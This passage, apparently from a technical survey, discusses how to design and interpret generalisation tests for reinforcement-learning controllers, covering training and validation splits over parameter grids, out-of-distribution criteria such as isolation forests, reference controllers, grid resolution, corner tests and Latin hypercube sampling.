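Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones, and plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score. The main exception is EPOpt-PPO with a feed-forward network, which, unlike a recurrent network, has no memory of earlier steps. This combination scored highest on the other two measures and beat plain PPO on all three. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it raised PPO's interpolation score from 40% to 81%. It improved on PPO in the three tasks with continuous commands but did worse in the three where the controller chooses from a short list of actions.

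Most of the other specialised methods failed even when no extrapolation was required. EPOpt-A2C solved the unchanged default task in only 2.5% or 9.9% of episodes, so it had learned too little for its low extrapolation score to show much about how well its skills transfer. Tuning was also uneven. According to the published lists of settings, A2C had 36 combinations for each type of network, and EPOpt-PPO had only three. The results are good evidence that variation in training helps a lot without special techniques, but weaker evidence against those techniques.

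The names of the summary scores also need care. "Interpolation" means training and testing on the same box, which measures fit. "Extrapolation" combines results from training at a single point with results from training on a box, which are quite different problems. It is the geometric mean of three success rates, so if any one of them is zero, the whole score is zero.

A setting outside the training range can be easier than one inside it. On Mountain Car, feed-forward A2C scored 80% on default, 84% on interpolation and 90% on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that many extreme settings combined a light car with a strong push, which makes the hill easy to climb, and their heat map of rewards supported this. They also trained and tested controllers on E, which shows what is achievable there, but none of the three summary scores includes that result.

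### Validation contexts for tuning

Before the final test, designers choose the learning rate, network size, history length and other settings. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to insurance, calls such tuning "generally an afterthought" in the field. Researchers typically train with several combinations of settings, average each combination's scores over different seeds and keep the one with the best average. If those scores come from the test contexts, the chosen combination's score is too high.

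For example, suppose that 20 settings of a method all have a true average return of 400, and that their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of the 20 will score about 437 on average. If it is tested again on fresh contexts, with the same amount of testing, its expected score is 400. A rival method with only one setting and a true average of 420 would on average score lower in the published comparison, even though it would perform better in use.

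A third set of contexts, for validation, keeps the test contexts out of tuning. The designer trains on the training contexts, compares settings and checkpoints on the validation contexts, and runs the test contexts once, after all choices are final. Packer and colleagues did part of this. They picked each algorithm's settings by its success on the version used for training, so the extreme version played no part in tuning the controllers trained on R. The default and interpolation scores lack this separation, because tuning and testing used the same version.

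Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) used all three sets in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots in one context, with two physical parameters at their normal values. They then drew 25 validation contexts and 100 separate test contexts, with each parameter between 0.1 and 3 times normal. An outer search tried modified reward functions, 60 at a time for up to 100 rounds. The only feedback from outside the training context was each controller's average return over the 25 validation contexts.

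Within each round, the search started all candidates from the same random positions so that none had an easier start. It drew new positions for the next round so that the controllers could not specialise in them. On the test contexts, the selected Hopper controllers averaged 1,674, compared with 622 for ordinary training in the single context and 1,260 for domain randomisation over all 26 training and validation contexts. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did better, averaging 4,956 against 3,992 for the selected controllers.

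The search could score up to 6,000 controllers on the same 25 contexts, so its validation scores would have been a poor guide to performance in other contexts. Using 100 test contexts avoids that problem but doesn't explain why the method works. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many controllers might help even if the reward never changed, and they propose testing this by running the same search with a fixed reward.

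They also tested on a 15 × 15 grid that extends to 4.5 times normal. Returns stayed high on most tasks when only one parameter was above 3, but fell sharply when both were. Dashed lines on the maps mark the validation range, which is labelled "in-distribution" even though the controller trained at only one point. The label makes sense because the validation contexts influenced which controller was chosen.

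Validation contexts therefore use up part of the range that could have been used for testing. For the car, a designer interested in extrapolation could validate on settings where at least one parameter is just outside the training range, at 65–75% or 125–135%, and neither is further out. The cells beyond that band would remain for the test. Scattering validation cells among the test cells would be a mistake, because a car with 140% power and 60% mass is almost the same as one with 145% power and 60% mass, so tuning on one is nearly the same as tuning on the other.

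### Twenty contexts instead of a grid

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* uses a common alternative to the grid, with 20 contexts for training, 20 for testing inside the training range and 20 for testing outside it. No context appears in more than one set. In one task, a controller pushes a small mass towards a goal. The mass and friction both range from 0.5 to 1.5 in the training set and the inside test set. In the outside test set, each lies between 0.1 and 0.5 or between 1.5 and 2.

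Because training uses only 20 fixed points, the inside set tests interpolation to some degree. With random points in a square, a test point is on average a little over a tenth of the square's width from the nearest training point. Training on freshly drawn contexts in every episode would soon fill these small gaps.

The outside set has the same limitation as Packer and colleagues' extreme version, because every continuous parameter is out of range at once. With two such parameters, the tests lie only in the four corners, with about five contexts in each. This is enough for an average score, but too few to show where along the mass axis a controller starts to fail. Parameters with only two values, such as a switch that reverses the motors, cannot leave their range, so the outside set in tasks with such a switch tests extrapolation only in the other parameter.

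The design has no separate validation set. The researchers kept the standard settings of the underlying learning algorithm, which reduces the need for one, but their own method still has adjustable settings, such as the length of the history and the share of inputs blanked out during training. A fourth set of 20 contexts for validation would require little extra computation, since tuning runs need evaluation anyway.

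### Choosing a split

The right split depends on what the designer wants to find out, and the choice can follow these steps:

1. List the conditions that the controller will meet in use, and note which of them the simulator can produce for training. Also note whether the parameters vary independently in use. If heavy vehicles usually have strong engines, the realistic settings form a diagonal band, and a box includes many that will seldom occur.

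2. Choose the training shape to match the question. To find out whether the controller copes with a known range, train on the full box and report the scores inside it as fit. To find out whether it can bridge gaps, leave a strip out or train on a few points. If training data exist only for one change at a time, use an L or a cross and test the missing combinations. To find out what happens when conditions exceed expectations, train on a box and test on a wider grid. Use a single point if only one version of the environment is available.

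3. Fix the test settings before training starts. For extrapolation, include settings with one parameter out of range as well as those with several, and report them separately.

4. Reserve validation contexts in a different region from the test contexts, and make every tuning decision there.

5. Measure how hard the test settings are. A second controller trained directly on them gives an estimate of what is achievable. If that costs too much, a conventional controller such as Gran Turismo's built-in driver can serve as the reference in each cell.

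## When is a test setting new in a way that matters?

On the power-and-mass grid, a car with 130% of normal power is out-of-distribution because training only went up to 125%. This rule is easy to apply, but it compares only the settings, and two cars with different settings can drive alike. Other studies classify a setting by how probable or how unusual it is, so the same setting can be in-distribution under one rule and out-of-distribution under another.

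### Boxes, intervals and the gravity of Pluto

A box is the natural criterion when training contexts come uniformly from a fixed range, because the range has a clear edge. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution can produce any value, although values far from the centre are rare, so the experimenter has to choose a cut-off.

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021), in *CARL*, varied gravity for a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently by firing its engines. They drew 100 training gravities from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.7 m/s², the gravity on Mars, and a standard deviation of 1.45 m/s². They counted a gravity as in-distribution if it lay within the central 95% of that distribution, about 0.9 to 6.5 m/s².

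| World | Gravity (m/s²) | Standard deviations from the mean | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3.7 | 0 | in |
| Moon | 1.6 | 1.4 below | in |
| Pluto | 0.6 | 2.1 below | out |
| Earth | 9.8 | 4.2 above | out |
| Neptune | 11.2 | 5.1 above | out |
| Jupiter | 24.8 | 14.5 above | out |

Pluto's gravity is only just outside the training range, and a 99% interval, which would extend to zero, would include it. On average, one or two of every 100 random training gravities would be as low as Pluto's, so the controller may well have trained in such weak gravity. Jupiter's gravity is outside the range under any sensible cut-off.

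The test covered five runs, with 100 landing attempts on each world, for controllers with and without gravity as an input. The controllers crashed least often on Pluto, even though it counted as out-of-distribution. Benjamins and colleagues explain that weak gravity leaves more time to land. But fewer landings there earned as much reward as the best ones on Mars and the Moon, probably because the controllers burned fuel as if for a harder descent. Pluto was therefore easy but still somewhat unfamiliar, which a crash count alone would not have shown. Both kinds of controller also landed some of the time on Earth and Neptune, but they crashed more often as gravity increased.

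An interval can also be misleading when the training values have a gap. If a controller trains only on cars with 75–90% or 110–125% of normal power, the interval spanning the central 95% of training values still includes 100%, which never occurred in training.

### Unusual cars and the isolation forest

Car models differ in many features at once, so a box or an interval is not much use for comparing them. For a second experiment in Gran Turismo, Grooten and colleagues gave each of about 500 cars an anomaly score based on features such as mass, length, width, weight distribution, wheel radius, and the types of power source and drive train. They held out the most unusual 20%, about 100 cars, and trained on the other 400 or so. The training set includes a Mazda3 and a Lamborghini Aventador. The held-out cars include a tiny racing kart, the extremely fast Dodge Tomahawk and a Toyota pickup truck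 that is much heavier and bulkier than most training cars.

The scores come from an isolation forest, an algorithm that measures how easily random cuts separate one item from the rest. It works as follows:

1. Pick a feature at random, such as mass.
2. Pick a random cut-off between the lowest and highest values of that feature, and divide the cars into those below it and those above it.
3. Repeat both steps within each group until every car is alone.
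4. Count the cuts it took to isolate each car. This number is the car's depth.
5. Build many such trees and average each car's depth over them.

An unusual car tends to end up alone after a few cuts. The usual score for item $x$ among $n$ items is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average depth and $c(n)$ is a typical depth for a collection of that size. An item of typical depth scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the depth gets smaller.

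For a single feature, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected depth. If the values in increasing order are $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the expected depth of the $k$-th one is

$$\bar h(w_k) = \sum_{a=1}^{k-1} \frac{w_{a+1} - w_a}{w_k - w_a} + \sum_{b=k}^{n-1} \frac{w_{b+1} - w_b}{w_{b+1} - w_k}.$$

Suppose five cars weigh 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 2,500 kg. The first cut falls somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 kg, and it has an 80% chance of landing in the gap below the heaviest car and isolating it at once. The formula gives that car an expected depth of 1.2, compared with 2.6 to 3.4 for the others.

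The method is worse at finding unusual items in the middle of a range. Suppose seven cars weigh 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,500, 1,800, 1,900 and 2,000 kg. The 1,500 kg car is 300 kg from its nearest neighbours, while the lightest car is only 100 kg from the next one. Yet the middle car has an expected depth of 2.9 and the lightest has 2.7, so the lightest counts as more unusual. This happens because isolating a car in the middle always takes at least two cuts, while one can be enough at the end of the scale. Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap needed to expose an item in the middle grows with the number of ordinary items around it. They also show that unusual items are harder to detect when they resemble one another, so similar karts could partly mask each other. Their exact formula does not apply to several features, but items in the middle still need extra cuts.

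Because of this bias, the 100 held-out cars are probably mostly extreme in some feature, like the kart and the pickup, while cars that fill a gap between two common types are more likely to end up in training. The test is therefore closer to extrapolation than to interpolation.

The units of each feature don't affect an isolation forest, because it always draws the cut-off between the lowest and highest values present. But it is equally likely to pick any feature, so an odd wheel radius can count as much as an odd mass, even if the radius doesn't change how the car drives. The 20% figure sets the size of the test set, so the same rule would label 100 of 500 cars out-of-distribution even if all 500 were nearly identical.

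### Large differences in settings, small differences in driving

On the power-and-mass grid, many cells outside the training box have a power-to-mass ratio that training covered, and this ratio largely determines how quickly a car gains speed. Within the training range, the ratio goes from 75/125 = 0.6 to 125/75 = 1.67 times the standard car's. At 50% mass, the seven power settings from 50% to 80% give a ratio in that range. At 100% mass, the nineteen settings from 60% to 150% do. Across all 21 masses, 315 cells have a ratio in that range, of which 121 are in the training box and 194 are outside it.

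| Cells outside the box | Total | Ratio covered in training | Ratio not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter out of range | 220 | 144 | 76 |
| Both out of range | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 320 | 194 | 126 |

About 60% of the "out-of-distribution" cells therefore have a power-to-mass ratio within the range covered in training. A car with 150% power and 150% mass is in a far corner of the grid, but it has the same ratio as the standard car. A car with 130% power and 75% mass is only one step outside the training range, but its ratio of 1.73 is higher than any in training. Of the cells whose ratios training didn't cover, 63 are too high and 63 are too low. The unfinished laps in the study cluster where the ratio is highest.

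But cars with the same power-to-mass ratio can still differ in top speed, braking and grip. Top speed depends on power and air resistance and hardly at all on mass. If air resistance is the only limit, top speed rises with the cube root of power, so the car with 150% of the standard power and mass is about 14% faster than the standard one, and the car with 50% of each is about 21% slower. Brakes with a fixed maximum force take longer to stop a heavy car. Tyres usually provide less grip per kilogram as the load on them increases, and the air pressing a racing car onto the track helps a light car more per kilogram than a heavy one. The cars in the 194 cells therefore have familiar acceleration but may behave unfamiliarly in bends. If two cars must match in both ratio and mass to count as the same, no car outside the box matches one inside it, because ratio and mass together determine power.

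Engineers find such ratios systematically through dimensional analysis, which combines physical quantities into numbers without units. Two systems with the same values of all these numbers behave identically apart from scale. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, measure how far apart two contexts are by the distance between their unit-free numbers. For a motor-driven pendulum, one of these is the motor's maximum torque divided by mass × gravity × length. Their original pendulum has a mass of 1 kg, a length of 2 m, gravity of 10 m/s² and a maximum torque of 8 N m, so the number is 8/20 = 0.4. Multiplying both the mass and the maximum torque by five leaves it at 0.4. Halving only the torque changes fewer settings, and by a smaller factor, but it lowers the number to 0.2 and so creates a different control problem.

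The original controller can't be used unchanged on the heavier pendulum, because its torque commands would be five times too weak. Pascoa and colleagues rescale its inputs and outputs to match the new system. In their simulations, the rescaled controller earned the original return wherever the unit-free numbers matched, provided that they also rescaled the reward weights and episode length. The matching pendulums had a tenth to ten times the original mass and length. Where the numbers didn't match, the rescaled controller was no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but it still did well in more contexts than the unmodified one. The same held for HalfCheetah and for a physical pendulum. Some of this rescaling may happen automatically for a car's controller, since a throttle command is normally a share of the engine's full power.

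Equal percentage changes in two parameters can also have very different effects, so distance from the training value alone may not predict whether a controller will fail. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) trained a controller on one standard simulated pendulum and then varied each parameter separately from 0.1 to 2.2 times its normal value. Changing the range of starting angles or starting speeds made almost no difference, but changing gravity, length, the simulator's time step or the maximum speed made the controller fail in many settings. The maximum speed caused trouble only below 0.7 times normal, with an abrupt change at that point, whereas both very short and very long pendulums were difficult, with a gradual change in between.

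### Three training shapes on CartPole

In the same study, Benjamins and colleagues examined how the shape of the training set affects the region in which a controller works. The task was CartPole, in which a controller keeps a hinged pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. They varied the length of the pole and the update interval, which is the time between simulation steps. They trained on a full box and on two shapes with arms, one with thick arms and one with thin ones.

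For each shape, they trained two kinds of controller, one context-blind and one with context values added to its observations. They trained each controller for 100,000 time steps, with ten runs of each kind. The tests used 1,000 randomly drawn contexts, with five episodes in each. The results appear as maps of return over pole length and update interval.

When trained on the full box, controllers with and without context both did fairly well inside the training region and in sizeable areas outside it, and the controller with context did well in a larger area. The hardest settings combined a long update interval with a very short or very long pole. Short intervals were easier, which makes sense because the controller can correct the pole more often. A setting with an interval shorter than any in training can therefore be easy even though it is new.

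A larger training region did not reliably produce a larger region of success. The controller with context handled more of the long update intervals than the context-blind one, and its advantage was greatest with the thin arms, the smallest of the three training sets. Benjamins and colleagues call this counterintuitive and leave it unexplained. One possible explanation is that each setting gets less practice when 100,000 steps are spread over a full box than when they are spread along two thin arms. Training each shape for longer would test that. Neither kind of controller reliably handled untrained combinations of trained values or values beyond the trained ones.

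According to the description of the experiment, the controller with context receives pole length and gravity, but the parameters that varied were pole length and update interval. If this is correct, the controller never received the update interval, and its advantage at long intervals is even harder to explain.

Two further experiments varied gravity. With gravity and update interval, the results were similar but weaker. With gravity and pole length, the context-blind controller did much better than before. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel out, so that the controller doesn't need to know either. The main text presents these as CartPole results, but the captions in the appendix name the pendulum task, for which the study gives the equations. In each time step $\Delta t$, the pendulum's angular speed changes by

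$$\left(-\frac{3g}{2l}\sin(\theta + \pi) + \frac{3}{m l^2}\,u\right)\Delta t,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $l$ is length, $m$ is mass, $\theta$ is the angle and $u$ is the motor's torque. Doubling both gravity and length leaves the first term unchanged, so the pendulum falls in the same way. The second term shrinks to a quarter, however, so the same torque has much less effect. The cancelling is only partial, and it works only if gravity and length change in the same direction. If gravity doubles and length halves, the first term is four times as large. The suspicion would predict good returns along one diagonal of the map and poor ones towards the other two corners, which is a more specific pattern than a good average.

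### Settings where the right action changes

No controller can succeed in some test settings. If gravity exceeds the engine's thrust per kilogram of the lander's mass, no sequence of commands will slow the lander's fall. Benjamins and colleagues warn that changing a parameter can lower the best achievable return and in extreme cases make a task impossible. Their library excludes absurd settings, such as negative gravity that would make a robot float away from its goal, but a broad grid can still contain impossible settings that are less obvious.

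In other settings, a good controller exists but would have to act differently than in training, and its observations don't reveal the change. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that a benchmark should avoid this. Their principle requires that a single controller be optimal in every training, validation and test environment. New starting positions satisfy it because the best controller for the original task is also the best from each starting point. Hidden changes in gravity or friction generally break it. A simulated robot typically observes only the positions and speeds of its joints at one moment, which isn't enough to work out gravity. If strong and weak gravity require different actions in the same state, a controller that receives only this observation can't act optimally under both.

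A designer who wants one robust controller may still be satisfied with training for the best average return. But the controller with the best average need not be the best in any particular environment. Irpan and Song focus on training and test environments drawn from the same distribution, so the problem arises even without extrapolation.

*Contextualize Me* makes the condition more precise. A context-blind controller can be optimal in two contexts unless the contexts share a reachable state where no single action is optimal in both. If a heavy and a light car always reached the braking zone at clearly different speeds, the controller could use the car's speed to decide when to brake.

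Irpan and Song propose giving the controller either the hidden parameter or a history from which to infer it. A history is only a partial remedy in a zero-shot test, because it starts empty. If two cars differ only in the strength of their brakes, their histories are identical until the controller first brakes, so it must approach the first bend at the same speed in both. Any time lost there is not a failure to generalise, because no controller with the same inputs could avoid it in both cars.

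### Separating difficulty from novelty

A low score in a test cell can mean that the setting is hard, that the controller lacks information, or that it was never trained there. Reference controllers trained at that setting can separate these causes. *Contextualize Me* defines the optimality gap as the best possible return minus the controller's return, averaged over contexts. The best possible return is usually unknown, so Benjamins and colleagues approximate it by training a specialist controller for each context.

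One experiment used CartPole with 64 pole lengths between half and one and a half times the normal length. One general controller trained on all 64 without being told the length, and 64 specialists trained on one length each. The general controller averaged at least 30 points less than the specialists and completed about 40% fewer episodes. This gap arose because the general controller had to handle many lengths without knowing which one was present, and perhaps also because it had less training on each. None of the gap came from new settings, since the test used the same 64 lengths as the training.

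A specialist alone therefore can't isolate novelty either. A second reference helps: a controller with the same inputs and learning method as the tested one, but trained on the whole test grid. Write $S(c)$ for the specialist's return in context $c$, $W(c)$ for that of the widely trained controller and $G(\pi, c)$ for that of the tested controller. Then

$$S(c) - G(\pi,c) = \underbrace{[S(c) - W(c)]}_{\text{cost of handling many contexts}} + \underbrace{[W(c) - G(\pi,c)]}_{\text{cost of not training here}}.$$

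These invented returns for three cars show how the references change the interpretation:

| Car | Tested controller | Trained on the whole grid | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 450 | 445 | 460 |
| Heavy, weak engine | 300 | 305 | 315 |
| Light, strong engine | 300 | 430 | 480 |

The tested controller scores 300 with both unusual cars. With the heavy car, even the specialist scores only 315, so better generalisation could add little. Novelty matters only with the light car, where including that car in training would add 130 points and specialising in it would add another 50.

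Both references have limits. A specialist may learn badly, which makes the setting look harder than it is. The widely trained controller has to cover four times the area of the original training box, so it needs more training to learn each part equally well. Its result for the standard car is a rough check on whether it had enough. Comparing the specialist's scores between settings is also risky because, as Pascoa and colleagues point out, returns are directly comparable only between physically equivalent contexts. Subtracting one controller's return from another's within the same cell avoids this problem.

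Training specialists for all 320 outside cells would be impractical in Gran Turismo, because even one six-day run per cell would add up to more than five years of training. A single run on the whole grid would take about six days if it needed no extra training, and we could check the resulting controller against a few specialists trained in the corners.

The published results already provide some evidence with less work, because one finished lap proves that a car can be driven round the track. SPARC finished all but one of its laps outside the training range, so impossible settings don't explain RMA's failures with light, powerful cars, except perhaps in that one cell. The oracle doesn't help measure difficulty, since it trained on the same range of settings as the others. The game's built-in driver is a partial reference. If it is faster than a learned controller, a better lap was clearly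 possible, but a controller that beats it may still have a lot of room for improvement, because the built-in driver may handle some cars poorly.

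## How fine must the grid be, and what happens with more than two parameters?

With two parameters and steps of five percentage points, an experimenter can test every combination. The 441 laps take about fifteen hours on one console if each lap lasts two minutes. But steps of five points can miss some failures, and each further parameter multiplies the number of laps by 21.

### Why one and two parameters out of range need separate scores

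The 441 cells of the power-and-mass grid fall into three groups:

| Parameters out of range | Cells | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 × 11 = 121 | 27% |
| One | 2 × 11 × 10 = 220 | 50% |
| Both | 10 × 10 = 100 | 23% |

Grooten and colleagues combine the last two groups in one average, which can hide a weakness when both parameters are out of range. A controller that finishes 98% of laps with one parameter out of range and 80% with both has a combined rate of 92%, the same as a controller that finishes 92% in each group.

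The mix of outside cells also depends on where the grid ends. If the experimenters had extended both axes to 25–175% with the same spacing, the share of outside cells with both parameters out of range would have risen from 31% to 48%. The average would then probably have fallen, even though the controller was the same.

Usaratniwart and colleagues tested their reward-shaping method, GERS ("generalization via evolutionary reward shaping"), on a 15 × 15 grid running from 0.1 to 4.5 times the default parameter values. The grid varies torso mass and floor friction for three walking or running robots, and mass and gravity for a pole balanced on a cart. On most tasks, returns held up with exactly one parameter above 3.0 times its default but fell sharply with both. If the grid values are evenly spaced, 100 cells have one parameter above 3.0 and only 25 have both, so a combined average would mostly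 reflect the easier group.

The limit of 3.0 is the edge of the validation range. Only the domain-randomisation controllers trained on settings from across this "in-distribution" area, so almost the whole map is extrapolation for the GERS and ordinary controllers.

Part of the sharp fall may occur because the motor is too weak when both mass and gravity are high. The force needed to catch a tilting pole grows roughly with mass times gravity. This product reaches 9 times its normal value within the validation range and exceeds that in every cell with both parameters above 3.0. Raising one parameter to 4.5 and leaving the other at its default makes the product only 4.5 times normal. Training a reference controller in the cells with both above 3.0 could show whether the motor is too weak there.

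On the 100 separate test settings, GERS averaged 927 against ordinary training's 527 on the pole task, and 2,566 against 2,155 on Ant, a four-legged robot. Usaratniwart and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but their test could not have found any with only five runs per method. The smallest possible p-value in a two-sided rank test with that many runs is 2/252, or 0.0079, and their threshold for significance was 0.00625, to allow for eight comparisons. On the pole task and Hopper, the p-value was exactly 0.0079, so every GERS run beat every ordinary run.

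### Failures between the test points

A failure region just under five points square can fit between four neighbouring test settings on the power-and-mass grid and go undetected. It would cover about 0.25% of the map, and a random sample of 441 settings would miss it about 33% of the time.

The grid usually does better than this worst case, because a square that large avoids every test point only if it lies almost exactly between them. The table gives the chance that at least one test lands in a randomly placed square failure region.

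| Side of the square (percentage points) | Share of the map | 21 × 21 grid | 441 random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.06% | 24% | 24% |
| 4.9 | 0.24% | 96% | 65% |
| 10 | 1% | 100% | 99% |

Long, narrow regions are a bigger problem. Suppose a vibration makes the car undrivable whenever its mass is between 96% and 99% of normal, at any power. This strip covers 3% of the map, but the grid misses it because its points jump from 95% to 100%. A random sample of the same size would put about 13 tests there. An experimenter can get most of the benefits of both methods by dividing the map into squares five percentage points wide and testing one random setting in each. However, neighbouring tests then no longer have exactly the same mass or power, so the effect of one parameter is harder to isolate.

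The spacing of the values matters as well as their number. On an evenly spaced version of the GERS grid, the first step, from 0.1 to about 0.41, quadruples the parameter, while the last step adds only 7%. For masses, equal ratios often work better. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) tests a pole on a cart with pole masses of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times normal, combined with three cart masses. The lightest pole was the hardest setting for most methods. Five evenly spaced values over the same range would have included only one pole lighter than normal.

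### What a limit on the rate of change would add

Test results alone say nothing certain about the settings between them. An assumption about how fast the return can change would fill the gaps. Suppose that moving one percentage point in any direction on the map changes the average return by at most $L$. With a spacing of $h$, the untested setting furthest from the grid is the centre of a square, at a distance of $h/\sqrt{2}$ from each corner. If all four corners have a return of at least $G_{\min}$, then everywhere in the square

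$$G(\pi, c) \ge G_{\min} - \frac{L\,h}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For $h = 5$, $L = 10$ and corner returns of at least 400, every car in the square must score at least about 365. Limiting the possible loss to 20 points would require 37 values per axis, or 1,369 cells.

$L$ is hard to find. The largest difference between neighbouring cells, divided by the spacing, is only a lower bound on $L$, because a steeper drop could lie between two tested points.

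Crashes break the assumption altogether. If a car just clears a wall at 130% power and hits it at 130.1%, the return drops by the full collision penalty, and no reasonable $L$ allows for that. In the racing study, the score jumps from around 1 to 2.0 when a lap is unfinished. Abrupt failures also occur in simpler tasks. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trained one-legged hopping robots, each with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, and found that they fell over at even slightly different masses. A controller trained on masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5 succeeded at almost all the masses tested.

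If starting positions vary, the share of episodes with a crash may rise gradually from none to all as power increases, even if the change is abrupt from any single starting position. *Taming the Adversary* uses 100 episodes per cell for each run on the single-pole task, which is enough to detect a gradual rise. One scored lap per run in each cell, as the racing results suggest, is too few. The designer can also record a graded safety measure, such as the smallest distance between the car and the wall, which often shows that a failure is near before it happens.

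### How the grid grows

The next table keeps 21 values per parameter, with a training range that covers the middle half of each axis.

| Parameters | Cells | Cells inside the training box | Volume outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 441 | 121 | 75% |
| 3 | 9,261 | 1,331 | 88% |
| 4 | 194,481 | 14,641 | 94% |
| 5 | 4,084,101 | 161,051 | 97% |

At two minutes per lap, testing one controller on the five-parameter grid would take more than 15 years on one console, or about nine months on twenty.

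More parameters also change what an out-of-range score measures. With five parameters, 16% of the volume has exactly one parameter out of range, while 78% has two to four. An average over the outside region would therefore mostly measure performance with several parameters out of range at once, even if the controller will usually encounter one change at a time.

Testing fewer values of each parameter reduces the number of simulations, but a grid with only three values can easily miss a narrow failure region. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) used a coarser grid to test a conventional motion planner, not a learned controller, on a simulated highway. They started with three parameters (the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, and the distance between them) at eleven values each,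 for 1,331 simulations. They then added the car's position in its lane, wind and road friction. Eleven values of all six would have required 1.77 million simulations, so they used between three and eleven values per parameter and ran 19,800.

### Maps of two parameters at a time

The other way to save tests is to give up on covering every combination. For the car with five parameters, the main options compare as follows:

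| Design | Tests | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vary one parameter at a time | 101 | All combinations |
| Map every pair of parameters | 4,101 | Combinations of three or more changes |
| Test every corner | 32 | The middle of the range |
| Latin hypercube or Sobol points | Any number | Rows and columns that isolate one parameter |
| Adaptive failure search | Any number, often tens or hundreds | Fair averages over the range |

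Two-parameter maps have been common for a decade. Rajeswaran and colleagues drew one for the hopping robot in 2016. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested controllers that had been trained at standard mass and friction while a second learned controller pushed the robot to destabilize it. The tests varied mass alone, then friction alone, then both together, with heat maps for Hopper and HalfCheetah. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) has the same kind of mass-and-friction map, averaged over ten runs. In both studies the training data occupy a single point on the map, whereas Grooten and colleagues could draw a box around their training range.

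Single-parameter sweeps are also still used. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes one for cart mass in the pole-balancing task, where most methods fail once the cart is heavy enough. Such a sweep takes little compute and is easy to read, but on most tasks in the GERS results, sweeping either parameter alone would have misleadingly suggested that the controller was safe well beyond 3.0.

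Mapping every pair of parameters fixes that problem but still misses failures that occur only when three or more parameters are away from their normal values. With five parameters there are ten pairs, and the other three parameters stay at their normal values in each map. A car might crash only when it is light, has a strong engine and has worn tyres, and none of the ten maps would include that car. In the five-parameter car example, half of the full volume has at least three parameters out of range, and none of that half appears on any of the maps.

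### Testing only the corners

If conditions get harder towards the ends of every parameter's range, the worst settings are at the corners, where each parameter is at its minimum or maximum. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compares corner tests with random ones. The task is to suppress vibration in a vehicle's drive system. Six physical quantities, including masses and the amount of play in the mechanism, varied by up to 50% either way, and two target output levels also varied, which gives 2⁸ = 256 corners.

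The experiment compared a conventional controller, a learned one, and a combination in which the learned part corrected the conventional one. Each learned method had five runs. The table gives the average tracking error, so lower is better.

| Controller | 100 random settings per run | 256 corners |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Learned | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Combined | 0.70 | 1.09 |

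The conventional controller had the lowest error at random settings and the highest at the corners. Random sampling would have been very unlikely to reveal this, because a random setting has only about a 1 in 390,000 chance of having all eight quantities in the top or bottom tenth of their ranges.

These corners are inside the training range, so extrapolation does not explain the reversal. The reversal shows that some parts of a high-dimensional training box are harder than others. But corner tests can miss problems that occur only away from the corners. For example, a car that vibrates badly only at normal mass would have acceptable lap times at every corner of the box.

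### Latin hypercube and Sobol points

A 21-by-21 grid tests only 21 values of each parameter, while a Latin hypercube with the same 441 tests uses 441 values of each. The experimenter divides every axis into 441 equal strips and places the tests so that each strip contains exactly one. If failure depends only on mass and occurs over 3% of that axis, about 13 tests would fall in the failing range, however many other parameters vary. A Sobol sequence, generated by a fixed formula, also spreads points evenly. The experimenter can extend it if the first tests leave questions open, but must choose the number of tests for an ordinary Latin hypercube in advance.

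With either design, 441 tests are still sparse in five dimensions. They correspond to fewer than four values per axis on a grid, so they can easily miss a small failure region that is bounded in every parameter. The results are also harder to interpret than those from a grid. No two tests have the same mass, so the experimenter can't hold mass fixed while varying another parameter, and has to fit a statistical model to separate the effects.

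Kim (2026), who works for the company behind the testing software, took this approach in *ROBOGATE* with a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The controller followed a script, so the results concern the sampling method rather than learned control. Kim first ran 10,000 tests, using Latin hypercube sampling to vary eight parameters, including friction and object mass. The arm succeeded in 33% of them. Kim then divided each numerical parameter's range into ten parts, kept the parts with success rates between 30% and 70%, and ran another 10,000 tests where those ranges overlapped. The arm succeeded in 64% of these tests.

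The extra tests show more precisely where success turns into failure, but the combined success rate of 49% is not an estimate for the original range, because it depends on how many tests Kim added and where. Looking at one parameter at a time can miss a boundary that depends on a combination of parameters, such as the car's ratio of power to mass.

### Searching for failures

An adaptive search uses every result to choose the next test. In Bayesian optimisation, a common version, the software runs a small set of tests and fits a statistical model that predicts the score at untested settings, along with its uncertainty. It then chooses a setting where failure looks likely, where little has been tested, or where there is a mixture of both. After testing that setting, it updates the model and repeats.

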